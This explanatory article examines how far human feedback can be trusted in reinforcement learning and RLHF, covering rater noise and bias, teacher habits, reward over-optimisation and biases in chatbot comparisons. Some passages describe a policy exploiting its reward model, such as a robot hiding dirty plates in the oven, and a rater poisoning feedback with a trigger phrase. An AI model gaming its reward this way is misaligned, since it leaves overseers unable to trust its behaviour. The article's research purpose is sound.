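# How far human feedback can be trusted in reinforcement learning: bias, manipulation and verification

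## What do people contribute to reinforcement learning, and where can it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. Programs trained this way play board games and video games, control robots and answer questions as chatbots. The rules of a game supply the reward, but most other tasks have no such score, so people have to guide the system by showing it what to do, correcting it, or judging what it has done.

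Human feedback is any input from a person that changes what a learning system does. A rater is anyone who gives this feedback, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user of the product. Raters can be careless or mistaken, and some have reasons to misreport what they think. How much this matters depends on where in training their input is used, and how.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a household robot is learning to clear the kitchen after dinner. At each moment it is in some state, for example with the plates on the table, its arm folded and the tap running. It takes an action, such as picking up a plate, which leads to a new state and a reward. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between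 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Traditional reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a household robot as an example where that function is hard to specify. Someone would have to decide in advance how to weigh a broken glass against ten minutes saved, and do the same for everything else that can happen in a kitchen.

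Even where a reward function exists, people have shaped it. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that human choices run through the whole process, even for systems that end up working alone. A specialist decides what counts as a state, and so what the robot can observe, and picks the real or simulated kitchens where it practises. If the robot has no heat sensor, praise and blame cannot teach it to treat a hot pan differently from a cold one. A simulated kitchen also leaves things out, so a policy that worked there can fail in a real one.

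People can also influence the robot's choices directly during training. They can demonstrate the task by guiding the arm through it, advise a particular move, stop the robot before it drops a dish, or rule out some actions altogether. Imperfect help can still be useful. Retzlaff and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Bareinboim in which learners that ignored human advice were more likely to end up with a poor policy, even though human decisions can be less accurate than the learner's. But demonstrations have limits. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a learner generally cannot reliably infer the reward behind a demonstration, it struggles to do better than its teacher, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Teachers' own habits can also bias what the robot learns.

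Finally, raters can supply the judgements from which the reward is derived. They might press a button for good or bad after each move, score a whole session out of ten, or watch two recordings and pick the better one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a system must first translate any such input into a reward signal, and this translation introduces assumptions about the rater. The most common form today is the preference comparison, in which a rater chooses the better of two behaviours. People find this easier than scoring because they don't have to keep a private scale consistent from day to day. However, one comparison carries little information, because it shows which behaviour the rater prefers but not how strongly.

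### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on human comparisons, then uses that model to train the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy.

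For the robot it would go as follows. The robot makes several attempts at clearing the kitchen, and raters see recordings of them in pairs. In attempt A it rinses the plates before racking them; in attempt B it racks them dirty. Each rater says which attempt is better. A reward model, typically a neural network, then learns to give every attempt a number r such that the numbers account for the choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

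P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters split evenly between two attempts with equal rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a difference depends on how often raters go against the majority. If they always chose A, the data would fit an arbitrarily large gap.

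The robot then resumes practising, and the reward model scores its attempts because people would be too slow and expensive. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise those scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Engineers may collect fresh comparisons on the new behaviour and repeat the cycle. The process is the same for a chatbot, except that the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply.

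This arrangement saves a great deal of human labour, but if a rater misjudges one pair of recordings, the reward model can repeat the error on every similar attempt.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each rater has a stable view of how good the two behaviours are and reports that view. It also assumes that raters make errors only at random, and more often when the two behaviours are close in quality. In the usual version, all raters share one set of rewards. Casper and colleagues describe the standard picture as a person whose wishes fit a single reward function, plus random noise, and say that it fails to reflect reality in several ways. One sign that these assumptions may not hold is that in three projects on language models, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

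That range is hard to interpret by itself. Two raters with identical values who both follow the formula would agree on only 61% of pairs with a reward difference of 1 (0.73² + 0.27²). So this much disagreement could come from random errors by people who share the same values, or from people who want different things. The standard method treats all of it as random error.

### Noise, bias, low effort and manipulation

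Noise is error with no consistent direction. A rater might look away for a second, or find the two attempts so close that they pick at random. The formula allows for this, and more data averages it out. At a reward difference of 1, a single rater picks the worse attempt 27% of the time, but a majority of 25 independent raters picks it less than 1% of the time.

Bias is error that points in a consistent direction. Metz and colleagues list precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback, because a rater can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In an example from Casper and colleagues, behaviour A is always worth 1, and raters always see that. Behaviour B is worth 10, but raters notice this in only 40% of cases and otherwise think B is worth nothing. In the kitchen, B might be turning off a hob that someone left on. A wins 60% of the comparisons. If the oversights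 are independent, collecting more comparisons makes the majority more likely to favour A, from about 85% of the time with 25 comparisons to about 98% with 101.

Assuming a less reliable rater does not solve this. A common variant of the formula has a reliability setting that ranges from random to near-perfect choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated raters with particular biases, including short-sightedness and over-optimism about what will happen next. Such raters do not match the formula at any setting above pure chance. A short-sighted rater of the robot might consistently and wrongly prefer whichever attempt empties the table fastest, whatever state it leaves the cupboards in.

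Low effort from raters can produce noise or bias. Employers often pay per example, as Casper and colleagues note, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. Suppose a rater clicks at random on half of the pairs. The order of the behaviours survives, but a true reward difference of 1 comes out as 0.47, and more data of the same quality will not correct it. If the random clicks fall mostly on long, tedious recordings, the reward model will understate the differences between those recordings but not between the others. A bored rater may instead follow a shortcut, such as always picking the recording on the left or the shorter one. Always picking the shorter one is a bias, and averaging over raters does not remove it if many of them do the same.

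In deliberate manipulation, a person giving feedback chooses errors for their effect. Someone in the household who cares only about the wine glasses might mark down every attempt that goes near one, to push the robot further towards protecting them than honest feedback would. This is called strategic misreporting. Poisoning means deliberately altering training data, in this case feedback, to change what a system learns. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. If that rater judges everything else honestly, the feedback will look accurate on almost every pair. More data helps here only if it comes from other people and covers the same cases.

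### Why training makes the errors worse

A reward model that ranks most behaviour correctly can still mislead training. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and a behaviour can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the raters never saw a cleaning robot put dirty plates in the oven, and the reward model has learned mainly to associate an empty worktop with approval. Once the robot happens to try the oven, it has a quick way to get a high score, and further training will make the habit more frequent. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on behaviour unlike what it was trained on, and that training moves the policy towards such behaviour.

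This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term for cases where optimising the stand-in improves behaviour up to some threshold and then harms it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of this size, so they put a reward model with 6 billion parameters in the place of the human and counted its "gold" scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. Proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised answers against the proxies. The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system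 draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the rate at which over-optimisation eats into it. The peak therefore lies at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning proper the curve was d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

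The labels in this experiment contained no rater error, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher. The fall came from imperfect learning alone, and real raters would add their own errors. Training the proxies on more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance.

Simple random error would not by itself make the true reward fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for reward and partly for luck, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, a behaviour that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is still, on average, 1 point better on the true reward. For the true reward to go down, as Gao and colleagues observe, the errors must have a different distribution or source. They might be very large in a few rare cases,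 for example, or depend systematically on the behaviour, as errors from bias and manipulation can.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) links how far it is safe to optimise to the amount of feedback. In its model, the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow in step with log M, because a smaller K leaves possible improvement unused and a larger one risks over-optimising against the proxy. Extra feedback has diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the best attainable gain by only about 41%, even if K grows in step.

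In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of the human, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. It still holds when labels are noisy, although the guaranteed gain then depends on how noisy they are. But this result assumes Bradley-Terry noise, which is independent from one label to the next, so the guarantee does not cover raters who all err in the same direction.

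The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. The reward model can recover if raters see the trick with the oven and mark it down, but raters who share a bias in its favour will approve of it again. Casper and colleagues warn of a loop in which overrated features fill more and more of the data while underrated ones disappear, until later feedback has few alternatives for correcting the mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished system against human judgments held back from training, among other checks. This test is good at catching a policy that exploits its reward model but weaker at catching flaws in the raters, because it relies on the same human approval as the training and is likely to share its errors.

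## How do people bias an agent they teach directly?

Raters who compare recordings usually work apart from the system they are training. In an older arrangement, a person, usually called the teacher, watches a robot or software agent act and responds immediately by demonstrating or suggesting a move, or by giving praise or blame. Often there is only one teacher, so that person's habits can shape the policy directly, with nobody else's to offset them.

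### What the learner can see

Some of the bias comes from the way people set up the lesson. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) taught a small wheeled robot to follow a pink ball, hide from it, or travel between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top. They built the robot's visual features by hand, and these recorded little more than where the two objects' colours appeared in the camera image. The teacher could not see the features while teaching. If the teacher had scolded the robot for approaching the ball while a child stood next to it, the robot could only have learned to avoid the ball.

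The choice of starting situations matters too, especially for a robot that learns from demonstrations. If the demonstrations all begin in a tidy kitchen and go well, the robot learns nothing about what to do after dropping a plate. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same problem in agents built on language models. A learner never copies the expert perfectly, so it eventually reaches a state that no demonstration covers, and its errors then compound. It also hasn't seen the results of any action the expert didn't take, which makes it hard to recover. Even a 1% chance of straying at each step gives a 63% chance of straying at least once within 100 steps.

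A teacher may also know things the learner can't see. Suppose the bowls are in the left cupboard half of the time and the right one the other half, and the teacher always knows which door to open. If a robot sees only two closed doors, the closest it can come to copying the teacher is to pick a door at random. Opening one door and then, if necessary, the other would always work, but the teacher never needs to search and so never demonstrates it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for cases like this, where copying a better-informed teacher gives a worse policy. The paper varies how much weight training puts on imitation, which helped on a suite of 13 tasks. Most of these were navigation tasks in which a program could compute the shortest path, so they are weak evidence about human teachers.

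A difference in viewpoint can also be harmless. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the human driver looks ahead and relies partly on sound. The learner has a full view of the surroundings, including the cars behind and to the side, and this is enough to imitate the driver.

### Demonstrations and advice

Even if it can observe its teacher perfectly, an agent that only imitates rarely does better than the teacher. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), imitators that have outperformed people typically did so by carrying out the same actions faster and smoothing out inconsistencies. Smoothing removes occasional mistakes, such as fumbling a cup, but doesn't correct one the teacher makes every time, such as overloading the dishwasher.

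The limit applies to learners with no other information about the goal. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that only imitated the expert matched the expert's performance, while one that also had some knowledge of the reward function consistently did better.

People also systematically change how they perform a task when they mean to teach it, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments in *Showing versus doing*. A teacher might take an exaggerated detour around a rug to show that the rug is off limits. A robot that treats this as normal walking could learn the exaggerated detour as part of the task.

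Imperfect advice can still be useful. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022; first circulated in 2020) gives a simulated example in which a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician sees the patient's hormone level, mood and economic circumstances, all of which affect the patient's health. For privacy reasons, the agent observes only the hormone level, although it has a complete model of how the treatment works. The physician does worse than a policy that treats at random, and the agent alone does no better than random. But an agent that also receives the physician's intended decision, and can overrule it, does better than either the physician or the agent alone.

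This works because the physician's decision carries information about what the agent can't see. Suppose, to simplify, that the drug helps half of all patients and harms the rest, depending on their mood, and that the physician misreads mood so badly that only 30% of the decisions are right. An agent that obeys the physician will be right 30% of the time, one that ignores the physician 50%, and one that does the opposite of what the physician intends 70%. A physician who tossed a coin would be right more often than this one but would be no use to the agent. In this setting, a consistent bias is more useful than noise, as long as the agent knows about it.

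Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the advice is never worse than the best one without it. They also show that the agent can safely ignore the advice when the person's decisions depend only on things the agent can observe too. Both results are about optimal policies, whereas a learner would first have to find out how the advice relates to the outcomes, from a full causal model or by experiment, and could get this wrong with little data. The proof also assumes that agent and adviser share the same reward, so it gives no guarantee when the adviser wants something else.

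### Praise, blame and what they refer to

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm treats a reward as an evaluation of the agent's last action or current state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) were among the first to check whether people use rewards this way. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The teachers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The learning algorithm did not use these clicks, but the researchers logged them to find out what the teachers meant by their rewards.

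All but one of the teachers succeeded, but many used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. The algorithm credits such an anticipatory reward to whatever the robot did last, which might have been putting down the eggs, rather than to the action the teacher hopes to see. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to take guidance as well as feedback, and a second group of teachers got significantly better results on several measures.

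The teachers in the first study also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most teachers already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its progress can't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped punishing it because they saw no reaction. They could not distinguish between these explanations in this study.

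Adding the same amount of praise to every step makes no difference if all attempts take the same number of steps, because every policy gains equally. But if the agent can make an attempt last longer, the extra praise rewards it for doing so.

### The dog that never goes indoors

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe an owner who wants a dog called Fido to walk along a path into the house, and who gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Say the house is three steps away, each step towards it earns 1 (including the last one, through the door), each step back earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight in gives a return of

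1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and ends the lesson. Stepping forward and back for ever gives

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

An agent that maximises reward will therefore pace up and down the path and never arrive. Even at the door, going in is worth 1, while turning back and continuing to pace is worth 4.74. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain.

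Mild punishment doesn't fix the problem. If each step back carries a penalty of 0.5, turning back at the door is still worth 2.1. The penalty has to exceed 0.71 before going in becomes the better choice. The owner could instead reward only the last step. Walking in would then be worth 0.81 and pacing would be worth nothing, but the dog would have to find the door without earlier rewards to guide it.

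To test whether people give feedback like this, Ho and colleagues showed 39 participants 24 virtual dogs, each making a single move on a small grid. Participants responded to each move on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them produced at least one positive reward cycle. Whether a cycle counted as positive depended partly on participants' own answers about which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would accept. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the forbidden garden, earned an average total of +1.20, where each response could range from −1 to 1. Another 80 participants used scales with only physical or only verbal feedback, and nearly the same proportions produced positive cycles.

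In the dog experiment, the average response across all moves was −0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero. So people in that experiment, unlike Sophie's teachers, had no general bias towards praise, but still produced the cycles. The two results are compatible because people in the dog experiment had to respond to every possible move, including many bad ones, while Sophie's teachers chose when to respond.

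Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise and blame mainly to communicate which actions are right. A learner built on that assumption starts with a range of policies the teacher might have in mind and, after each response from the teacher, gives more weight to the policies that would make that response likely. Given the same biscuits, this learner would infer that Fido should walk to the house and go in, so the feedback is biased only relative to an algorithm that tries to maximize it.

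But the participants meant different things by their feedback. Fifteen roughly followed the expected pattern, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to say that the path was allowed and the garden was not. A learner that treats every reward as a sign of a correct move would misinterpret the second group's rewards.

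### Feedback that depends on past performance

Teachers also judge an action against what they have come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds the dog was scripted to do badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. The researchers compared the groups' responses to the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

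| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the step, and the others criticized it. The difference between the last two groups was not significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people distinguish improvement from no improvement than that they grade their feedback on a fine scale.

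*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls feedback of this kind policy-dependent. The usual way to express it is the advantage function

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle one has an advantage of about +1 for an agent that nearly always picks the worst action, and about −1 for an agent that nearly always picks the best. When the agent picks the middle action every time, its advantage is zero, which fits the observation that teachers stop praising what they have come to take for granted.

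Treating such feedback as a fixed score can undo earlier learning. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, an earlier method that estimates a score for each action from the teacher's responses and picks the action with the highest estimate. They used many quick rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot stayed still, as intended. But after the teacher rewarded it once for this, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst of rewards, so it lowered the estimated score for staying still.

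COACH treats each response as an estimate of the advantage, so any positive response strengthens the action. It learned all five behaviours tested in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that required combining earlier lessons. The teacher was one of the researchers who developed COACH and used strategies it was designed for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would perform with an untrained teacher.

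In an earlier field experiment, many people taught the same agent, and one of them gave almost a fifth of the feedback. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program released into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent, and anyone could reward or punish it. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of these users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, and one responded 594 times.

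The researchers expected a few people to dominate, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of those present. For the most active user, Cobot learned to choose a favourite word game 99% of the time. For most others, the policy stayed close to random because they had given Cobot too little feedback to learn from.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even though it had learned what its most dedicated teachers liked. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons: users got bored with things they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users stopped responding. The second reason fits the advantage account, although fatigue could also make people respond less. Sophie's teachers instead gave more rewards per action as training went on, and said in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping. A drop in feedback is therefore hard to interpret without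 knowing what the teacher thinks the agent has learned.

### How should a learner model its teacher?

Most methods handle human error with the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options. Under this model, a person chooses option i with probability proportional to exp(βrᵢ), where rᵢ is the option's reward and β is the person's reliability. When β is 0, the choice is random.

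Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that this model is too simple and that a realistic one must be personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may evaluate an agent differently from a careless one, and a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still judge it competently. A doctor assessing a medical system is likely to take more care than someone using a phone assistant. Teachers also learn, get tired and lose interest during training.

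The experiments partly support this. With the virtual dogs, praise for a step turned into criticism. Changing β can't explain that if the step has a fixed value, because β only controls how random the responses are. The split between the two groups in the study by Ho and colleagues suggests that some teachers differ in method, not just reliability. But neither result requires a detailed psychological model. COACH handles the first by changing what a response is taken to measure, and a learner could handle the second by considering two teaching styles instead of one.

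Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results. Their paper sets out research questions but does not test an alternative. A richer model can also explain the same feedback in more ways. A scolding might come from a strict teacher who is slightly annoyed or a lenient one who is very annoyed, and a learner with only one teacher may be unable to tell which. Estimating each teacher's reliability would help with random errors, but it would not reveal what the teacher meant by the scolding.

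In later work, Metz and colleagues treat each response as depending on the current state of the person, the interface and the agent. The person's state includes knowledge and exhaustion. A learner could then discount a tired teacher's responses. It would need to measure tiredness, though, and a teacher who stops giving feedback may be satisfied rather than tired.

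## Do comparisons of chatbot answers record what raters want?

Someone who rates chatbot answers for a company usually just reads two answers and clicks on the better one. Reward model training treats each click as evidence that the rater has a stable view about which answer is better. Whether the rater had such a view depends on what the company asked and how it asked.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

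People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers on political issues changed almost at random when interviewers repeated the questions months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some feedback on chatbots similarly comes from raters who have no preference, and that researchers should check whether raters have preferences before working out how to combine them.

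Raters have to give a rating even when they have no opinion, for example when scoring a polite reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues call such a rating a non-attitude, and it carries no information about what the rater values. Researchers can test for non-attitudes by showing a rater the same item again later and checking whether the rating changes.

A rater may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Suppose a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the chatbot replies that it has no strong opinion. A rater might approve of this reply when thinking about balance but dislike it when thinking about evasiveness. Researchers can detect a constructed preference by rewording the item without changing its meaning and checking whether the rater's choice changes. Such preferences can still be informative. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts,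 the Bradley-Terry formula represents this as a reward difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference like this can be reasonable, but they worry about choices that depend on surface wording, which the system shouldn't learn from.

Raters can understand the same question differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one person and comforting to another. Repeating or rewording the question won't reveal this, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently. Researchers would have to interview raters about how they read the question, or check statistically whether groups with similar preferences answer it differently.

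A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings. It also fits the rater's related opinions and predicts the rater's actual choices. Ghafouri and colleagues think many comparisons meet this standard, particularly where one answer is clearly better than the other. They mainly doubt value-laden judgements, such as whether an answer on a political subject is neutral.

To measure how unstable ratings are, researchers searched two public datasets for people who had scored similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But this figure includes different answers to the same prompt, which may have deserved different scores. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and answers, and in only 44 of those, both answers came from the same model. In the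 most extreme case, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They had already picked out these ratings as inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but a rater might instead have been reacting to what came before, as people did when they judged the same step by a virtual dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment.

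In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Inattention is a simpler explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

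Inconsistency in PluriHarms also seems to go with lower harm scores. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a rater who puts every dangerous request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

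All of this evidence comes from scores. Comparisons don't depend on a rater's private scale, so they could be considerably more stable.

### Unnoticed swaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied comparisons using a method from research on "choice blindness". In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

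Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Participants chose the better answer in each pair and had to explain half of their choices on a new page, which showed only one answer, presented as their choice. In four trials, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to share a name with Venus, the morning star. The next page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

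The swap came after the choice, so the 91% reflects how well people remembered or monitored what they had chosen, and whether they spoke up. Someone can have good reasons for choosing one of two unfamiliar texts and still fail to recognise it a moment later. The figure is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, and the company's records contain the original choice.

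The explanations suggest that many of the original preferences survived the swap. In 69 of the 200 trials, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had first chosen, even though the other answer was on the screen. In 42, the reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either. Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of the "undetected" swaps may have been noticed but not reported.

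Some choices may also have been nearly arbitrary, because Wu required only that the wording of the two answers differ by more than about a tenth. A person who sees little difference between two answers has little preference to remember. Giving people the same pairs again without any deception would test stability better, but Wu leaves that for future work.

Wu's experiment gives a stronger reason to distrust written explanations as a check on raters, because 42 of the explanations gave specific reasons for favouring an answer that the writer had just rejected. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' social skills, uses such a check, requiring raters to justify every preference so that each decision rests on evidence.

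### Confidence, length and formatting

A rater who always picks the more confidently worded answer would pass a test of consistency over time, but would reward errors whenever the wrong answer was worded more confidently.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were advised to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

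| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on at most about 60 answers. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to explain that way. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

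Carelessness is not an obvious explanation either. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also tended to mark the misplaced answers as factually wrong, although being off topic doesn't make an answer false. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

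Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone may impress raters, or better answers may sound more confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines particular phrases in four older preference datasets. Raters chose answers with hedges such as "I think" 9% less often than plain ones, but they also slightly preferred plain answers to ones with phrases such as "I'm certain". In a separate trivia game, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, which suggests that a plain statement already sounds confident.

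A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more than the raters did. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain version should therefore win more than 99% of the time. The test used only the opening words of an answer, so the gap might be smaller for complete answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. This finding is about reward models, which may exaggerate any bias their raters had.

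Some evidence suggests that the bias reaches the finished chatbot. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined older GPT and Llama models and found that versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions with RLHF did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. But the models differed in other ways too, and Hosking's team calls this evidence preliminary.

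Raters also tend to reward longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the ratings they gave. Among answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for the model and the answer's position, an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and in refusals and disclaimers with one 2.14 points lower. Length had the strongest association of any feature, although the survey of priorities had not asked about it. Still, the measured features of the text explained only a small part of the variation in ratings within conversations. The model and position accounted for 19.5% of it, and adding all the text features raised this to 25.6%.

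Formatting is hard to separate from length because longer answers tend to contain more of it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French website where visitors choose between answers from two chatbots. In one analysis, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, but the figure fell to 11.0% after adjustment for length and language. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, these odds correspond to winning about 55% of the time before the adjustment and 53% after it.

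People may also prefer longer answers because these contain more useful material. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, and raters preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers later had 12 of the raters judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, but they conclude that even this cannot isolate a bias towards length, because shortening an answer usually changes what it says.

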